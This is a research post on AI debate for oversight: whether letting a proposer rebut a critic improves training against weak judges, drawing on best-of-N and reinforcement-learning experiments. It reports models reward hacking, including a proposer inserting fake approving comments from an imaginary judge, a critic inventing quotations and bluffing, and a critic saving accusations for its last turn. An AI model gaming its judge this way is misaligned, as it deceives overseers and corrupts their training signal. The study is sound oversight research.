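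Suppose Alice's answer is correct and the judge is weak. If Bob invents an error, the judge sides with him 60% of the time, but if he makes a genuine but minor criticism, only 20% of the time. Training will teach him to invent errors. Now suppose Alice can reply and usually shows that the error isn't there, so inventing one works only 10% of the time. The minor criticism now wins more often, so training will teach Bob to stop inventing errors. If researchers then deleted Alice's replies from the finished debates, the verdicts might stay the same, because Bob's speeches would no longer contain invented errors for her to answer, even though he stopped inventing them only because she could reply. Prompted debaters can't show this effect, because losing a debate doesn't change how they argue in the next one.

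Replies can also weaken a debater's incentive to be right. Alice's incentive depends on how much more often the judge approves her correct answers than her wrong ones. Suppose Bob's made-up claims have lowered these rates to 45% and 40%, a gap of five points. If her replies raise them to 80% and 45%, the gap grows to 35 points and her incentive is seven times as strong. If her replies raise both to 80%, she has no incentive to be right, and the rebuttal round has made the training worse.

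Success therefore means that Alice gives more correct answers, whatever the later speeches look like. Kenton and colleagues, who ran the main training experiment in 2026, would keep only her first answer once the model is deployed. Bob's critique and any rebuttal are there only to improve the training signal, and Bob may even lie if that leads Alice to answer correctly. Arcadia Alignment add that the judge doesn't have to become more accurate either, as long as its scores are informative on average.

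### Selecting the most persuasive speeches

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection to imitate training: a model writes many versions of a speech, and the researchers keep the one that does best with the judge. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. The full set, including 50,000 rebuttals, cost about $500 per question. The judge, a weaker open model (usually Qwen3.6-35B), answered yes or no to whether the solution was correct, and the researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score.

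The table shows an invented tree small enough to work through by hand. Each number is the judge's probability that the solution is correct. Before any critique, the judge gives the correct solution 0.60 and the wrong one 0.80, because the wrong one reads better.

| Solution | Critique | After the critique | After the weaker rebuttal | After the stronger rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Minor quibble | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
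| Correct | Invented error | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | Real flaw | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Wrong | Vague complaint | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

With no critic, Alice submits the wrong solution. If Bob can choose the most damaging critique and Alice cannot reply, the correct solution falls to 0.25 and the wrong one to 0.30, so she still submits the wrong one. The last column shows the scores after Alice's best replies. Bob now attacks the correct solution with the quibble, which leaves it at 0.65, because the invented error would leave it at 0.70. He attacks the wrong solution with the real flaw, which leaves it at 0.40. Alice therefore submits the correct solution. Her choice changes because she could answer the invented error, even though Bob never raises it.

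In this example, rebuttals would help Alice even if the debaters chose their speeches at random. With random critiques and rebuttals, the correct solution would average 0.59 and the wrong one 0.53, so she would submit the correct one. With random critiques and no rebuttals, the averages would be 0.40 and 0.50, and she would submit the wrong one.

The actual experiment used a softer kind of selection. Best-of-n draws n speeches from the pool, possibly drawing the same one twice, and keeps the best. If a pool has N speeches and r is a speech's rank, counting from the worst, the chance of keeping that speech is

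(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no drawn speech ranks higher, and the second is the chance that every drawn speech ranks lower. The best of 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. Solutions, critiques and rebuttals each have their own n, so the researchers could strengthen one kind of speech without changing the others.

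The 28 questions came from three sets: LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F-Lean (proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step). Sonnet got each question right sometimes, but in no more than 60% of attempts. On LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions to please the judge raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, which is reward hacking. Adding a critique countered this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further.

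| Questions | Effect of adding a rebuttal on accuracy | Effect of selecting the best rebuttals | Debate compared with more thinking by the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Higher | No clear difference | Debate did better |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Higher | No clear difference | Debate did better |
| miniF2F-Lean | Lower | No clear difference | More thinking did better |

The control for extra computation in the last column makes it unlikely that the gains on programming and puzzles came only from the models writing more. But it doesn't show whether a rebuttal helps more than a second speech of the same length that ignores the critique.

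In the Lean proofs, the rebuttal made the judge approve more solutions while the share of correct ones fell. This may be because the judge could not check the debaters' claims. The critic's instructions were to look for theorems that don't exist in Lean's library, and the proposer's were to defend a challenged theorem by giving its name and what it requires. A judge without access to the library can't tell a real theorem from a plausible invented one. For programs, the proposer's instructions were to trace the code on the input that supposedly broke it, which gives the judge steps to follow.

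The study used only 28 questions, ten of them on programming, so a few unusual problems could have produced these patterns. But the researchers found the same general trends with several other debaters and judges, and with 30 more questions that they drew at random from those Sonnet sometimes solved. Letting the judge reason before scoring the programs made little difference, except that it improved accuracy when there was no critic.

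### Does it matter which rebuttal Alice picks?

The argument that replies deter false claims assumes that Bob chooses his critique with Alice's reply in mind. In this experiment, prompted critiques and rebuttals did about as well as ones selected to win.

A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post suggests why. Sampling more critiques and rebuttals can help by averaging out noise in the judge's scores, or by finding the speech that hurts the opponent most. Averaging had a large effect, while finding the most damaging speeches had a minimal effect except on the programming questions when the debate included both a critique and a rebuttal. Deterrence would be expected to appear in that case, but the main results for the same questions were too noisy to show whether selecting stronger critiques helped.

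One programming problem shows the benefits and limits of selection for the critic. A token moves at random on a tree with N arms, each M steps long, and the program must calculate the average number of moves needed to visit every point, starting from the centre. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the example in the problem. In the weaker critique, the critic tried two arms of length one, calculated an average of 6 moves and concluded that the formula happened to be right for that case. In the stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 for the same case and concluded that the formula was wrong. The judge put the probability that the program was correct at 0.59 after the weaker critique and 0 after the stronger one.

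The true average is 5. The first move always reaches the end of one arm, and getting from there to the end of the other takes four more moves on average. So the stronger critique reached the right conclusion through a faulty calculation. In a rebuttal, the proposer could have pointed out that 4 was wrong, and this might have persuaded the judge to accept a program that was also wrong.

Best-of-N selection can only pick speeches that the model already writes, whereas training can gradually produce speeches that the model would almost never have written at first. Selection also treats each question separately, so it can't show whether a model would learn a trick that works on the judge across questions. The debaters also had no hidden reasoning, to save money, so critics often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. This made the judge suspicious of the real one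 too.

### Training with and without a rebuttal

In an August 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues trained debaters with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that speeches with higher rewards become more likely. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice and Bob on competition maths problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. As before, A means that the judge reads only Alice's solution, AB adds Bob's critique, and ABA adds Alice's rebuttal.

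The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's original final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the remaining share, so six votes out of eight gave her 0.75 and him 0.25. In ABA, Alice's rebuttal earned the same reward as her solution. To train a critique, the algorithm kept Alice's solution fixed, sampled several critiques of it and continued each debate to a verdict. Bob's reward in ABA therefore reflected Alice's rebuttal, as the deterrence argument requires.

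Alice's accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 72.6% in A and 74.7% in AB. When the researchers instead rewarded her for matching the true answers, it peaked at 77.3%. The critique therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth. None of these runs included a rebuttal, so the 45% measures what a critique adds. They comprised three runs of A, four of AB and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that AB had the higher peak, but said this was overconfident because their calculation treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

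They consider it more important that AB stayed near its peak. In A, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell, so on a task without known answers, nobody could have told when to stop training. Alice had learned to include fake comments from the judge or Bob in her solutions, and did so in about 90% of them by the time training was 30% complete.

In one problem, a boss places letters 1 to 9 in order on top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary types letter 8 before lunch, and the solver must count the possible typing orders for after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive later in the afternoon. Alice's solution included an imaginary Bob who "can't find flaws" and an imaginary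 judge who approved, and the real judge accepted it. A real critic could have pointed out the mistake in one sentence.

In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, debates with a rebuttal (ABA) had no advantage over those with only a critique (AB). Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, ABA did best, followed by AB and then A, both in Alice's accuracy and in how well the judge's verdicts kept matching the truth (measured by MCC). The weakened judge with ABA led to almost the same accuracy as the standard judge with AB.

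### Two debates

The published transcripts suggest why the standard judge could manage without a rebuttal. In one AB debate, Alice correctly solved a problem about logarithms, and Bob objected that she had used a condition inconsistently. The judge checked the algebra and both of her solutions and found that Bob had misunderstood her method. The judge ruled for Alice, and a rebuttal could only have repeated what the judge had already worked out.

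Kenton and colleagues also give an example of a rebuttal helping the weakened judge. The problem is to find two numbers x and y such that y = ¾x and x^y = y^x. Alice correctly found x = 256/81 and y = 64/27. Bob told the judge to look closely at her calculation of a derivative, which he called crucial, but he didn't claim to have found an error. In her rebuttal, Alice said that Bob had misrepresented her, restated the derivative and called his criticism "baseless", and the judge ruled for her in a four-sentence decision.

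It's hard to tell whether the rebuttal was needed. Alice's answer doesn't depend on the derivative, because she found x by substituting ¾x for y and then checked both numbers in the original equation. Saying so would have been the most useful reply, but she instead defended the step Bob had challenged, in slightly different words. The judge mentioned only that her original solution was correct and that Bob had offered no valid challenge to it. The researchers would have had to ask the same judge for a verdict without the rebuttal to find out what it contributed.

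### Fabricated quotations and word limits

Training made Bob more combative than his main prompt told him to be. That prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded. When he was trained with a different prompt, which told him to attack as strongly as he could, he ended up arguing in the same way. The reward mattered more than the instructions, which is a reason not to rely on prompted debates to predict what trained debaters will say.

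With the standard judge, Bob learned to point out steps Alice had skipped and to quibble about ambiguous wording, but this seldom won him a majority of the votes. With the weakened judge, he routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely said that she had misread the problem. Almost all his valid criticisms were about numbers or symbols she had copied incorrectly. In ABA, Alice responded with bold type, capitals and accusations.

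Kenton and colleagues also limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, and reduced a speaker's reward in proportion to any excess. They did this because the judge tended to believe longer speeches. In preliminary experiments without limits, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Alice's solution had no word limit, and both debaters could think privately for as long as they liked.

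The word limits stopped the collapse, and Alice's accuracy was similar under all three, even though Bob became more aggressive at 150 words and sometimes dominated. However, a debater may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake or properly answer a false accusation. For example, it may take several sentences to show that a quotation invented in one sentence misrepresents a calculation.

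Kenton and colleagues attribute Bob's dominance partly to the order of speaking, since he can adapt his critique to Alice's solution while she has to prepare for any critique he might make. A rebuttal lets her adapt too, which might make word limits less necessary, but they report no ABA runs without limits. Even with a rebuttal, a judge who trusts longer speeches might side with whoever wrote more.

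### Better arguments or a counterweight to Bob?

A rebuttal could have helped the weakened judge by leading Bob to make better criticisms or by counteracting his bad ones. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation. Kenton and colleagues report that the first two speeches in ABA resembled those in AB, where Bob relied mainly on bluffs. If the prospect of a reply had made bluffing a losing strategy, he should have bluffed less in ABA. The rebuttals weren't much better, but after reading them the judge paid more attention to the mathematical details.

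Rebuttals might still deter fabrication in other settings. A shouted denial may not be enough to stop a fabricated quotation from helping Bob, especially if the weakened judge has no room to check it. Bob would have a stronger reason to avoid fabrications if the judge reliably punished them after a good rebuttal. But that judge might also be able to reject his bluffs without a rebuttal, as the standard judge did in the logarithm debate. Deterrence may therefore work best with judges who can check a claim once someone shows them where to look but wouldn't have found the problem themselves.

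The rebuttal also gave Alice the last word, which could have made the judge more lenient towards her. But MCC improved, and leniency alone would not raise it, so the judge must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Still, Alice might have achieved the same with a second speech that explained her solution again without mentioning Bob's critique.

Researchers could test deterrence separately by training one Bob in AB and another in ABA, having both criticise the same solutions, and counting the fabricated quotations. If the Bob trained in ABA fabricated less even when nobody would reply, the rebuttal round would have improved his arguments, not just cancelled out their effect. The similarity Kenton and colleagues noticed suggests the difference would be small, but their analysis was qualitative and only partly systematic.

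Another of their experiments complicates the idea of a counterweight. They told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge in AB, which has no rebuttal to correct Bob. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as in AB without those instructions. She learned to ignore the instruction to give wrong answers because solving the problems still earned her more reward. A misleading critic therefore doesn't always stop the proposer from learning, and correcting the judge may improve the verdicts more than Alice's answers.

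Honest rebuttals may also be difficult to learn. The researchers kept Alice fixed and trained Bob with access to the true answers. Bob learned reasonably well when they rewarded him for recognising whether Alice's solution was correct, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. If so, a debater defending a correct answer might also learn slowly, while fabricating quotations or writing in capital letters is rewarded sooner.

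### When the critic can speak again

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar, concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to debate competition maths problems before a weaker judge. Wells and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer, as Kenton and colleagues did, but Arnesen and colleagues had not done so in their earlier self-play training. The proposer's answers became more accurate, but the critic also learned to mislead the judge with spurious criticism.

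In the longer version of the debate, the proposer could answer the critique, but the critic spoke last. The critic learned to say at first that the solution seemed correct, then denounce it once the proposer could no longer respond. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge was rejecting correct answers much more often.

The proposer in this debate had a chance to reply, but the critic could avoid a reply by holding back an accusation until the proposer could no longer answer. Bob can't do this in ABA because he has to make his whole case before Alice's rebuttal. Of the remedies for the advantage of speaking last, a rule against new arguments at the end fits this case best, because a critic with simultaneous turns could still save a new accusation for its final speech.

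The proposer kept improving even as the judge rejected more of its correct answers. Training compares several attempts at the same problem, so a correct answer that wins three votes in ten still gets a higher reward than a wrong one that wins one. Kenton and colleagues point out another difference from their own experiment. The model in Wells and colleagues' experiment could already solve most of the problems at the start, and Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the model's progress may have come from learning to work within that limit.

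Researchers can use a more reliable check on a critic's bluff than the proposer's rebuttal. Wu et al. (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a critic to name one thing that was probably wrong with an answer, such as a single fact in a biography of Michael Jackson. An external validator then checked that fact, so the critic could win with forceful language or an invented error only if the validator made a mistake. But this works only when researchers have a validator for the disputed point. A rebuttal doesn't need one, so it may still be useful for research plans or other work that nobody can check automatically.

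Wu et al. also found that a critic that kept learning worked better than a fixed one. Kenton and colleagues similarly found in preliminary experiments that fixed critics did no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment found that prompted critics were good enough, but its selection method put much less pressure on the proposer. A fixed critic may work until the proposer learns which mistakes the critic misses. The same could be true of fixed rebuttals, although none of these training runs compared them with rebuttals that improved along with the critic.

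### Why good strategies may go unlearned

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, June 2026) tested prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which one side estimates the probability that the other's smaller claims are true. Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models to debate this way on questions with checkable answers about long texts. Although the rewards followed the theory closely, the debaters settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator. Training may therefore not find the honest strategy, even when it is the best one in theory.

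*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. Earlier theory assumes that the debaters know what will convince the judge. In this paper's model, they have to work out which of a set of possible judges they face, and each debate tells them only the verdict, not the true answer. In some problems, debaters who try to defeat each other never learn to give the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn to after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating critic still raises objections, but chooses ones that will make the verdict informative.

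They also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, 1,000 wrong labels need not cause many more than 1,000 extra mistakes. But in some debate problems, if the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. With d = 20, 1,000 wrong verdicts could lead to on the order of 20,000 mistakes.

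This result is about the hardest problems, and its debaters are too unlike language models for the numbers to apply to a real training run. But it gives another reason why a rebuttal round could matter more in training than its effect on verdicts suggests. If replies correct even a small share of wrong verdicts, they could prevent many more mistakes in what the model learns. They could also add many more if they mislead the judge just as often, as the rebuttals in the Lean proofs may have done.
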